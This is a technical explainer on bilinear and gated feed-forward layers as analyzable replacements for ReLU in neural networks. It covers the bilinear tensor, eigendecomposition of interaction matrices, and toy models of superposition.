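# Bilinear and gated layers as analyzable replacements for elementwise nonlinearities in neural networks

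## Background: feed-forward layers, gates and superposition

A bilinear layer in a neural network computes two different linear projections of its input and multiplies them element by element. It can replace the fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that most networks use. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) argued that this replacement would make trained networks easier to explain, because researchers could use linear algebra to analyze the layer directly from its weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) then tested the idea on image classifiers and small language models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. The layer predates its use in interpretability and came out of work on making language models more accurate.

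### The feed-forward layer and its gated variants

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. Both layers add their output to a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put the feed-forward layers' share of a standard transformer's parameters at two thirds, so an explanation that omits these layers leaves most of the model unexplained.

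An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix L, which projects it up to a larger number of hidden units, or neurons. It then applies a fixed function to each hidden unit separately, and a matrix D projects the result back down. The simplest common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a function between the two matrices, the layer would be equivalent to multiplying x by the single matrix DL.

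A gated linear unit, or GLU, has a second up-projection, R. It multiplies Rx, unit by unit, by the "gate", which is Lx after some function has acted on it. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several choices of that function inside transformers, without bias terms. With ⊙ for unit-by-unit multiplication, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Output | Function acting on Lx |
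|---|---|---|
| ReLU | D max(0, Lx) | ReLU |
| GLU | D(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) |
| ReGLU | D(max(0, Lx) ⊙ Rx) | ReLU |
| GEGLU | D(GELU(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | GELU(z) = zΦ(z), with Φ the normal cumulative distribution |
| SwiGLU | D(Swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | Swish(z) = zσ(z), also known as SiLU |
| Bilinear | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | none |

The ReLU layer has one source of nonlinearity, the ReLU function. GLU, ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU have two, the activation function in the gate and the product. The bilinear layer keeps only the product. It is still nonlinear because doubling x doubles both Lx and Rx, which quadruples the output. It is called bilinear because the output is linear in either projection when the other is held fixed.

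Every gated layer has three weight matrices (L, R and D) where the ReLU layer has two, because the gate and the value it multiplies each need their own projection. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units in the gated layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With 768 inputs, both kinds of layer have about 4.7 million weights. The gated layers mostly outperformed the ReLU layer, and the bilinear layer did better than ReLU but slightly worse than SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

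Model builders have adopted gated layers. Of the 12 open models examined in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models use SwiGLU and the two Gemma models use GEGLU. An analysis that works only for bilinear layers therefore doesn't apply directly to the models people use. But SwiGLU layers are closely related to bilinear ones. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2026) writes ReLU as its input times a hard switch, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and Swish as its input times a soft switch, the sigmoid. A SwiGLU hidden unit with gate row l and value row r therefore computes σ(l·x)(l·x)(r·x), which is a bilinear unit times a soft switch. When l·x is large and positive, the switch is close to 1, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*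 (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats strongly active gated neurons as approximately bilinear.

In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, l·x measures how strongly the context calls for a verb next, r·x measures the current evidence that the next word is "review", and the unit's output direction also represents "review". When a verb is due, the unit strengthens the prediction of "review" if the evidence favors that word. If the evidence is against it, the product is negative and the unit weakens the prediction. In a SwiGLU layer, the switch nearly silences the unit when the context clearly rules out a verb. A bilinear unit has no switch, so two strongly negative projections give the same output as two positive ones of the same sizes.

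### Features, neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers describe a network's internal vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector's component along that direction gives the feature's strength. The evidence for directions is good in some cases, most famously word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But the concept of a feature is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions and commits to none.

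Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated features. For example, in the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. For example, three features, A, B and C, can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Projecting the stored vector onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If A is on at strength 1 and the others are off, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are interference, the signal that one feature's readout picks up from another feature with an overlapping direction. A ReLU after the readout sets both to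 zero, which leaves the correct strengths. If A and B are both on at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU removes only the false reading for C, leaving A and B at half their true strength. This error matters little if features are rarely on together. If each is on one time in 20, independently, A and B are on together one time in 400.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this sort and found that the networks arranged features as opposite pairs on a line, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Superposition required sparse features, meaning features that are rarely active, and a nonlinearity to filter the interference. A purely linear network kept as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. A ReLU alone does not remove positive interference, such as that between neighbours in a pentagon, and the trained networks learned a small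 negative bias that pushed these false readings below zero. The toy networks show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues left open how far the geometry carries over to large models.

Superposition and polysemanticity are related, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. From this and from their own failed attempts, Bricken and colleagues concluded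 that no change of architecture would give language models in which every neuron has one meaning. Their argument does not weaken the case for bilinear layers, which does not depend on each neuron having one meaning. Sharkey aimed to make the computation between features analyzable, whichever directions the features occupy.

Recent results have also partly restored confidence in neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, controlled a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement with about a hundred neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of the learned features researchers use in place of neurons, but that its moderate activations still mix several meanings.

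### What the weights of a ReLU layer leave out

Take the layer D max(0, Lx) and fix an input x. Each hidden unit is now either on, in which case it passes its value through unchanged, or off. Let M(x) be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then the output is

D M(x) L x,

and for this input the layer acts as an ordinary matrix, D M(x) L. Move x far enough and some unit switches, M(x) changes, and a different matrix takes over. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term activation pattern for a combination of on and off units that some input produces. To describe the layer completely in terms of matrices, one would need a matrix for each pattern.

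There can be a great many. By a formula in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), a layer with n inputs and h hidden units, biases included, divides its input space into at most

C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n)

regions, where C(h, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of h. Three units on a two-dimensional input allow 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, which three lines across a sheet of paper will confirm. For 768 inputs and 3,072 units the maximum exceeds 10^700. A trained layer need not come anywhere near it, but a list of matrices is plainly not a workable description.

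No finite set of coefficient arrays can reproduce a ReLU layer exactly, however large the arrays are. Arrays that give a fixed strength to every pair or triple of inputs define a polynomial. A polynomial that is zero on a half-space is zero everywhere, whereas a ReLU unit is zero on only half of its input space.

Sharkey describes the difficulty using a "modifier" vector m(x), which scales each hidden unit's value before the down-projection. For ReLU, its entries are the zeros and ones of M(x); for a general function σ, the entry for a unit with input z is σ(z)/z. Sharkey argues that finding the modifier requires running the input through the layer, which already uses the nonlinear computation one is trying to explain. He calls the way ReLU layers build features "non-decomposable".

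A ReLU unit is on exactly when its row of L has a positive dot product with the input x. That row is visible in the weights, but it does not determine the effect of any one feature. Suppose feature A contributes +1 to a unit and feature B contributes −2. At full strength, A turns the unit on if B is absent but makes no difference if B is also at full strength. When hundreds of features feed each unit, the effect of A depends on all the others at once. In a bilinear layer the modifier is Lx, which is linear in the input. The weights therefore fix how much each pair of features contributes, whatever else is present, and a single three-way array, the bilinear tensor, holds all these amounts.

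### Explaining a network from its activations or from its weights

Most current work sidesteps the problem by running the model on a large body of data and looking for structure in the activations. Its standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, feature i has strength

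f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i,

and the reconstruction of x is b_d plus the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Here W_e is a learned matrix and b_d and b_e are learned biases. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. For a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

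An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a network but, as Pearce and colleagues object, not how the layer computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a feature for Polish surnames that enters a feed-forward layer and helps activate a later feature. An experiment on one sentence can establish that the Polish feature has this effect there, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether the Polish feature sometimes activates without affecting the later one.

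Their remedy is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active ReLU layer trained to predict the original layer's output from its input. An SAE, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct its own input. The transcoders' weights then give fixed connection strengths between the features of one layer and those of the next. However, these weights belong to the transcoders, not the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the layers they imitate and found that transcoder features matching a single neuron tended to reappear across training runs, while the rest varied more.

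Weight-based interpretability analyzes a model's parameters without running data through it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied it to attention-only transformers by multiplying the weight matrices along each path from input token to output. They could not extend the method to feed-forward layers because they could not linearize through the GELU. A bilinear layer removes that obstacle, but data remain relevant. As Sharkey points out, the directions that matter in a layer's output depend on which inputs occur as well as on the weights, and a large entry in the weights may concern a pair of features that never appear together.

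The usefulness of replacing elementwise nonlinearities with bilinear layers depends partly on how bilinear layers handle superposition. ReLU layers can pack in extra features partly because the ReLU clips interference to zero. A bilinear layer does not clip, so it may share its dimensions among features differently, or share them less. The replacement is also useful only if models with bilinear layers perform close enough to standard models for people to train them, and if their weights decompose into few enough parts for a person to read.

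## The 2023 proposal: writing a bilinear layer as a tensor

The main result of Sharkey's note is an algebraic identity that expresses a bilinear layer as a tensor. The note contains no experiments. Pearce and colleagues added the steps that let a person inspect the tensor, chiefly an eigendecomposition.

### From one hidden unit to a three-way array

Take one hidden unit, with gate row l and value row r. Its value is the product of two dot products, which multiplies out to

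(l·x)(r·x) = (Σ_j l_j x_j)(Σ_k r_k x_k) = Σ_j Σ_k l_j r_k x_j x_k.

The unit therefore computes a weighted sum over pairs of inputs, in which the pair (j, k) has weight l_j r_k. The matrix l r^T holds these weights, with l_j r_k in row j and column k, so the sum is x^T(l r^T)x.

Each hidden unit has a matrix of this kind, and stacking the matrices gives an array with three axes. Pearce and colleagues usually also multiply in the down-projection D, so that the first axis runs over the layer's outputs instead of its hidden units:

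B_ajk = Σ_h D_ah L_hj R_hk.

Output a of the layer equals Σ_j Σ_k B_ajk x_j x_k, where B is the bilinear tensor. This formula holds for every input x, so the layer does not switch between different formulas in different regions of the input space.

For a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, B has about 453 million entries, nearly a hundred times as many as L, R and D together. Researchers can compute any slice of B from these three matrices without storing the whole array. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) point out in *CP-MLPs* that the trained weights already give the tensor as a sum of simple terms, one for each hidden unit. Such a sum is a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. But nothing in training makes these terms the easiest to understand, so it is worth looking for others.

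The tensor is also partly redundant. Since x_j x_k = x_k x_j, only the sum of B_ajk and B_akj affects the output, and one can replace both entries with their average. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + M^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (M − M^T)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, because the number x^T A x equals its own transpose, x^T A^T x, which is −x^T A x, so it must be zero. For a single hidden unit, the symmetric part is ½(l r^T + r l^T).

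This step, symmetrisation, halves the number of entries and also removes differences in the weights that don't affect the layer's output. For example, swapping l and r in any hidden unit, or doubling l while halving r, changes the weight matrices but not the output. An analysis that starts from L or R alone can pick up these differences. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) shows that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal.

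### Output directions and eigenvectors

Questions about a layer usually concern one output at a time, such as why it makes a particular next token more likely. Let u be the direction in the output space that stands for the thing of interest. For a token, this is its unembedding vector, whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the token's score, or logit. Writing y for the layer's output, its component along u is

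u·y = x^T Q x, with Q = Σ_a u_a B_a,

where B_a is the slice of the tensor for output a. Q is the interaction matrix for u. Its entry in row j and column k gives the strength with which inputs j and k together push the output along u. Taking u as the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors gives a Q that describes what makes the layer favour one token over the other.

With 768 inputs, Q still has nearly 300,000 distinct entries, which is too many to read. But because Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem of linear algebra applies. It states that

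Q = Σ_i λ_i v_i v_i^T,

where the eigenvectors v_i have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalues λ_i are real numbers. Substituting this into x^T Q x gives

u·y = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

The eigendecomposition turns a sum over pairs of inputs into a sum over eigenvectors. Each term is the squared projection of x onto one eigenvector, multiplied by its eigenvalue, so each eigenvector contributes to the output independently. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output along u, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

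The smallest interesting case is y = x₁x₂, which one hidden unit computes with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). The matrix l r^T has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Symmetrising splits the 1 between the two off-diagonal corners:

| Q | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. The sum of squares is therefore

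y = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4.

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, this is (16 − 4)/4 = 3, the product of the inputs. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the unit is an AND gate. When only one input is 1, both squares equal 1 and cancel, so the output is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first square is 4 and the second is 0, so the output is 1.

Every hidden unit has this structure. Arefin and colleagues use the identity

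(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)²

to show that a unit whose two rows point along different lines supplies one positive and one negative square. From this they derive the exact number of units that a given Q requires. If Q has p positive and n negative eigenvalues, the number is the larger of p and n. A Q with five positive and three negative eigenvalues needs five bilinear units, whereas a layer whose units each square a single projection would need eight. They trained small networks on targets with eight inputs and found that the error stayed high at one unit below the predicted number and fell to the limit of machine precision once the network had enough units.

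The same count shows that the architecture does not guarantee a simple Q. Since each unit adds at most two to the rank, 384 units are enough to give Q 768 non-zero eigenvalues, and the layer above has 2,048 units. The eigendecomposition is then exact but no shorter than Q, because it replaces a 768-by-768 matrix with 768 eigenvectors of 768 numbers each, and every choice of u needs its own decomposition. It makes Q easier to interpret only if most eigenvalues are close to zero. In that case, Q can be approximated by keeping only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, which gives the best approximation of rank k. Whether trained layers meet this condition is an empirical question. In the image classifiers and small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of the output.

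### Three starting points

How to take the tensor apart depends on which features a researcher already knows.

If they have features for both the input and the output, for example from two SAEs, they can rewrite the tensor in terms of those features and read off the interactions directly. Let f_b and f_c be the directions of two input features and e_a the direction that the output SAE uses to detect output feature a. The strength with which b and c jointly drive a is

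Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k e_ai B_ijk f_bj f_ck.

To get the activation of feature a, one multiplies each of these strengths by the activations of b and c, adds the results and applies the SAE's ReLU. Only pairs in which both features are active contribute. The SAEs that Pearce and colleagues trained for a small language model have 2,048 features, which form about 2.1 million pairs, but only 30 features are active at a time, so at most 465 pairs contribute to any one output. The sum is exact except that it omits the effect of any part of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct.

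If they know only the output features, they use each one as u and compute the eigenvectors of its Q, as above. These eigenvectors then serve as input features, and they come from the weights alone. If the output directions span the output space, their interaction matrices together contain the whole tensor. To reconstruct the tensor, Pearce and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of u vectors (a generalised inverse that also works for non-square matrices), because similar output directions would otherwise be counted twice.

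A researcher who has no features to start from can use a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which Sharkey had suggested in 2023. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version that flattens the two input axes into one, so that B becomes an ordinary matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which one can decompose into eigenvectors as before. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical stroke (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, chiefly 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find this much easier to interpret than going digit by digit. They expect the method to be more useful, but also to need more computation, when there are many outputs.

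### Biases

A bilinear layer without biases can express only products of pairs. It gives the same output for x and −x, and it cannot pass a single input through unchanged or add a constant. In a transformer this matters less than it might seem, because the residual stream carries the input past the layer anyway. Adding a bias to each projection restores what is missing:

(l·x + b)(r·x + c) = (l·x)(r·x) + (c l + b r)·x + bc.

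Pearce and colleagues call the three parts the interaction, linear and constant terms. The linear term arises because each bias multiplies the other projection, whereas a bias in an ordinary layer only adds a constant before the nonlinearity. For example, the unit (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) expands to 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂, which contains all three terms. With inputs of 0 or 1, this unit is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

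The tensor analysis carries over with one change. Append a constant 1 to the input, so that x becomes (x, 1), and append b to l and c to r. The layer is then bilinear in the longer input, and everything above applies to it. For the NOR unit the interaction matrix becomes

| Q | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Symmetrisation splits each linear term equally between the last row and the last column, and the bottom right corner holds the constant. An eigenvector of this matrix has an extra entry v₀ and contributes λ(v·x + v₀)². The extra entry shifts where the square is zero, so the contribution no longer has to be the same for x and −x.

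Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not hurt performance. The exception was an image task in which the network had to decide whether a similarity score passed a threshold. They also report that networks often fail to learn to use biases and instead find quadratic patterns in the data that happen to stay roughly constant.

### Transformers with feed-forward layers

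Elhage and colleagues use a method they call path expansion to write the logits of a transformer with a single attention layer as a sum over paths. One path runs directly from the current token's embedding to the output, and one runs through each attention head.

A feed-forward layer placed after the attention layer receives the sum of all these paths. At a given position its input is x = e + Σ_h a_h, where e is the embedding of the current token and a_h is the output of head h. An elementwise nonlinearity ends the expansion there, but a product of two sums multiplies out. For an output direction u with interaction matrix Q,

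u·y = e^T Q e + 2 Σ_h e^T Q a_h + Σ_h Σ_g a_h^T Q a_g.

Sharkey's version of this equation has four groups of terms because he keeps L and R separate, counting "embedding through L, head through R" and the reverse as different paths. After symmetrisation these two groups are equal, so the middle term has a factor of 2. A model with 12 heads has 91 distinct terms: the embedding with itself, the embedding with each of the 12 heads, and 78 pairs of heads, including each head with itself.

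In the middle term, e^T Q a_h, the current token and an earlier token jointly affect the prediction even when the attention is fixed, which attention alone cannot provide. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, the current token helps determine how much a head attends to an earlier token, but once the attention is fixed, the effect on the prediction depends only on the earlier token. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, read terms like e^T Q a_h from a one-layer model trained on children's stories. For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon as the current token.

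The expansion is quadratic only if the heads' attention patterns are held fixed, because those patterns depend on the input through a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into proportions. Like Elhage and colleagues, Sharkey omits layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input. He also works out only the one-layer case, leaving deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs of the first, so its terms are products of up to four inputs.

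### Studying how features are built

Sharkey's most speculative claim is that one might understand a layer by studying the rule by which it builds its output features, without examining each feature. Researchers have suggested that a network might represent exponentially many features relative to its neurons, although nobody had observed this when Sharkey wrote. If it is true, listing and checking every feature would be hopeless. Sharkey borrows an analogy from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah: a person can understand a program by reading its code, without going through the enormous number of inputs it can accept.

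In a bilinear layer this rule has a simple form. If the input is a combination of features, x = Σ_i a_i f_i, then

u·y = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j f_i^T Q f_j.

Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise" nonlinearity. Three active features give six numbers, one for each feature with itself and one for each pair. The same Q also gives the interaction between any two directions, including features that nobody has listed. To that extent the analogy with code holds, but nobody can read a Q with hundreds of thousands of entries, so the claim depends on finding a short description of it.

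Sharkey proposed looking for one in each projection separately. He treats Rx as a set of "default" output features that the modifier Lx acts on, and he suggests finding the basic directions of each with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values in the data are statistically independent. But swapping l and r in any hidden unit leaves the function unchanged, so a layer with 2,048 units has 2^2048 equivalent ways to divide its rows between L and R, and each could give different default features and modifiers. The eigenvectors of Q avoid this problem because symmetrisation makes Q the same for every such division.

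### What the eigenvectors can miss

Eigenvectors have a different weakness, which is that they must be perpendicular. The layer itself does not require this. The product x₁x₂ has infinitely many exact forms as a difference of two squares, since for any non-zero number α

x₁x₂ = [(αx₁ + x₂/α)² − (αx₁ − x₂/α)²]/4.

The eigendecomposition gives the version with α = 1 because the two directions are perpendicular only in that version. All the other versions predict the same outputs.

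This matters most for features in superposition, whose directions overlap by definition. Suppose two features have directions given by unit vectors f and g, 60 degrees apart, and the output is (f·x)² + (g·x)². The eigenvectors of Q then point along f + g, with eigenvalue 1.5, and f − g, with eigenvalue 0.5. A researcher inspecting them would see a blend of the two features and a contrast between them, rather than either feature alone. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to be worst when Q has many sizeable eigenvalues. As a possible remedy, they suggest applying dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the tensor itself, since a dictionary's directions need not be perpendicular.

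Features that don't overlap can also end up mixed. The output x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ combines two unrelated AND gates, and its Q has the eigenvalue ½ twice. When an eigenvalue repeats, any perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane is equally valid. The pair (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 keeps the gates separate, while (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 mixes them. Trained weights rarely produce exact ties, but when two eigenvalues are close, small changes in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors a long way. The plane they span is much more stable. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related method that learns quadratic features from a model's activations, where the autoencoders recovered a stable subspace of the input even though the individual directions differed. An earlier paper on the same method, *Finding Manifolds With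 Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), argues against relying on low rank at all, because neural representations typically span all the available dimensions.

Even a well-separated eigenvector v can have more than one meaning, because its contribution is a square and so is the same for inputs along v and along −v. In their digit classifier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants. They expect this to be more common in language models, where most features are absent from any given input, so one eigenvector can represent several features that seldom occur together.

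Perpendicular directions are the right ones for some problems. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as addition modulo 97, whose exact solution breaks down into perpendicular wave patterns. It proves that, as training moves Q towards a target matrix, each of the target's perpendicular components grows in strength independently of the others. The proof assumes that the learned Q already lines up with those components and that training compares Q with the target directly, whereas real training compares outputs. The result supports using eigenvectors for tasks with this kind of structure, but there is no obvious reason to expect language to have it.

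The results also depend on u. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used the unembedding vector of "swim" in their story model, the leading eigenvectors picked up grammatical patterns that would suit any verb. They got eigenvectors about water and swimming only after subtracting the average unembedding vector of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". The unembedding supplies a list of candidate directions in a shallow model, but there is no such list in the middle of a deep model, where Pearce and colleagues take u from SAEs, which they have to train on data. Higher-order SVD needs no data, but its output directions are also perpendicular, so it has the same difficulty with output features that overlap.

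## Small models of superposition: bilinear layers compared with ReLU

The more bilinear layers use superposition, the more overlapping features make them hard to interpret. Researchers have studied superposition in small ReLU networks where they know every feature because they generated the data. There is much less evidence about bilinear layers, and most of it is algebraic.

### How ReLU networks store extra features

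The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have to squeeze n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, and the network uses the same matrix to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

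Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i.

A network with five features and two dimensions stores more features as they become sparser. If every feature is always on, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranges all five in a pentagon.

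The reason is visible in the loss. When features are very sparse, most inputs that matter have exactly one active feature. If that is feature i at strength 1, the error is

I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)².

The first term is the loss from misreading feature i, and the sum is the loss from interference in the outputs for the other features. In a linear network the sum contains (W_j·W_i)² instead, so a negative overlap adds as much loss as a positive one, and storing an extra feature never reduces the total loss. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss, and with a negative bias, small positive overlaps add none either. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that, for two models of sparse inputs, a suitable bias makes the output non-zero for exactly the active features.

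Small models of superposition need a nonlinearity because the loss penalizes nonzero outputs for absent features. *Alternative models of superposition* uses a loss that counts only errors on active features, and dozens of features fit into two dimensions without a nonlinearity. Under the usual loss, a bilinear layer can't clip the false outputs to zero as ReLU does, so it has to suppress them another way.

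### Three features at 120 degrees

Three features in a plane are enough to show the difference. Feature A has direction (1, 0), B has direction (−½, √3/2) and C has direction (−½, −√3/2), and their strengths are a, b and c. The stored vector (x₁, x₂) is the sum of the three directions weighted by these strengths. As before, the ReLU readings are (1, 0, 0) when only A is on and (½, ½, 0) when A and B are both on.

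A bilinear layer without biases can read A with one hidden unit:

(x₁ − x₂/√3)(x₁ + x₂/√3) = x₁² − x₂²/3.

In terms of the strengths, this is (a − b)(a − c). It equals 1 when only A is on, and 0 when only B or only C is on, because one of the factors is then zero. Rotating the unit by 120 degrees gives the units for B and C, so the readings for A alone are (1, 0, 0), the same as with ReLU.

When A and B are both on, the readings are (0, 0, 1), so both active features read as off, and C, which is off, reads as fully on. This happens because the three directions add up to zero, which makes A plus B equal to −C. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for −C as for C, however many hidden units it has.

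With biases, the layer can average each quadratic reading with the linear one. The readings are then (1, −¼, −¼) when only A is active and (¼, ¼, 0) when A and B are both active. One hidden unit per feature is still enough, because each averaged reading needs only one product, as in ½(a − b + ½)(a − c + ½) − ⅛ for A.

The layer can do better if each output draws on all three hidden units. Let r_A be the linear reading of A, and let u_A = (r_A + ¾)², with u_B and u_C defined in the same way. Then

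reading of A = (4u_A + u_B + u_C)/9 − ⅜

agrees with the ReLU reading for every combination of on and off features. The table gives the readings of A, B and C, with the total squared error in the last two columns.

| Readout | A on | A and B on | Error, A on | Error, A and B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, −½, −½) | (½, ½, −1) | ½ | 1½ |
| ReLU | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 0 | ½ |
| Bilinear, no biases | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
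| Bilinear averaged with linear | (1, −¼, −¼) | (¼, ¼, 0) | ⅛ | 1⅛ |
| Bilinear, biases and shared units | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 0 | ½ |

The match in the last row holds only for features that are fully on or fully off. If A alone is on at strength ½, the ReLU readings are (½, 0, 0), while the bilinear readings are (⅜, −1/16, −1/16). At strength 2, the ReLU readings are (2, 0, 0) and the bilinear readings are (3, ½, ½). A ReLU reading without a bias scales with the feature's strength, so clipping removes the interference at any strength. A quadratic can cancel the interference at one strength, but not at every strength.

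In this example, sparsity also affects whether superposition lowers the expected error. The alternative to the triangle is to store A and B at right angles, read them exactly and always read C as 0. If each feature is on independently with the same probability, the triangle has the lower expected error when that probability is below about 46% with ReLU, or below about 12% with a bilinear layer without biases. On this calculation, a bilinear layer without biases should need considerably rarer features than a ReLU layer before it starts using superposition.

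Quadratic readouts can also recover only a limited number of features exactly, even if only one feature is ever on at a time. Exact readouts of different features are linearly independent functions, and the quadratics in m coordinates without linear or constant terms form a space of m(m + 1)/2 dimensions. In a plane the limit is therefore three features, which the triangle already reaches. With biases the limit rises to m(m + 3)/2, or five in a plane. A ReLU readout has no such limit for on-off features, because a suitable negative bias can make its output zero for every feature except the one it reads, however many there are around the circle. But with 768 dimensions the limit is 295,296 features even without biases, and a layer that tolerates small errors can exceed it.

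### Hidden units shared among interactions

In these storage examples, features share the dimensions of the input. When a bilinear layer computes something, pairs of features can also share its hidden units.

Suppose a unit's gate row reads features A and C, and its value row reads B and D. With d for the strength of D, the output is

(a + c)(b + d) = ab + ad + cb + cd.

The unit computes four interactions, so if the layer needs only ab, the other three are interference. If all four features are independent and equally common, A and D are active together as often as A and B, so sparsity alone doesn't remove the interference. The layer has to use other units to cancel the unwanted products, unless those pairs of features never occur together.

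With many units, the cancellation can come from random weights. In one construction, the features are on-off and each hidden unit squares a single projection, as a bilinear unit does when its two rows are equal. Each unit gives each feature a random weight of 1 or −1. The AND of features i and j can then be read by multiplying each unit's output by half the product of its weights for i and j, and averaging over all units.

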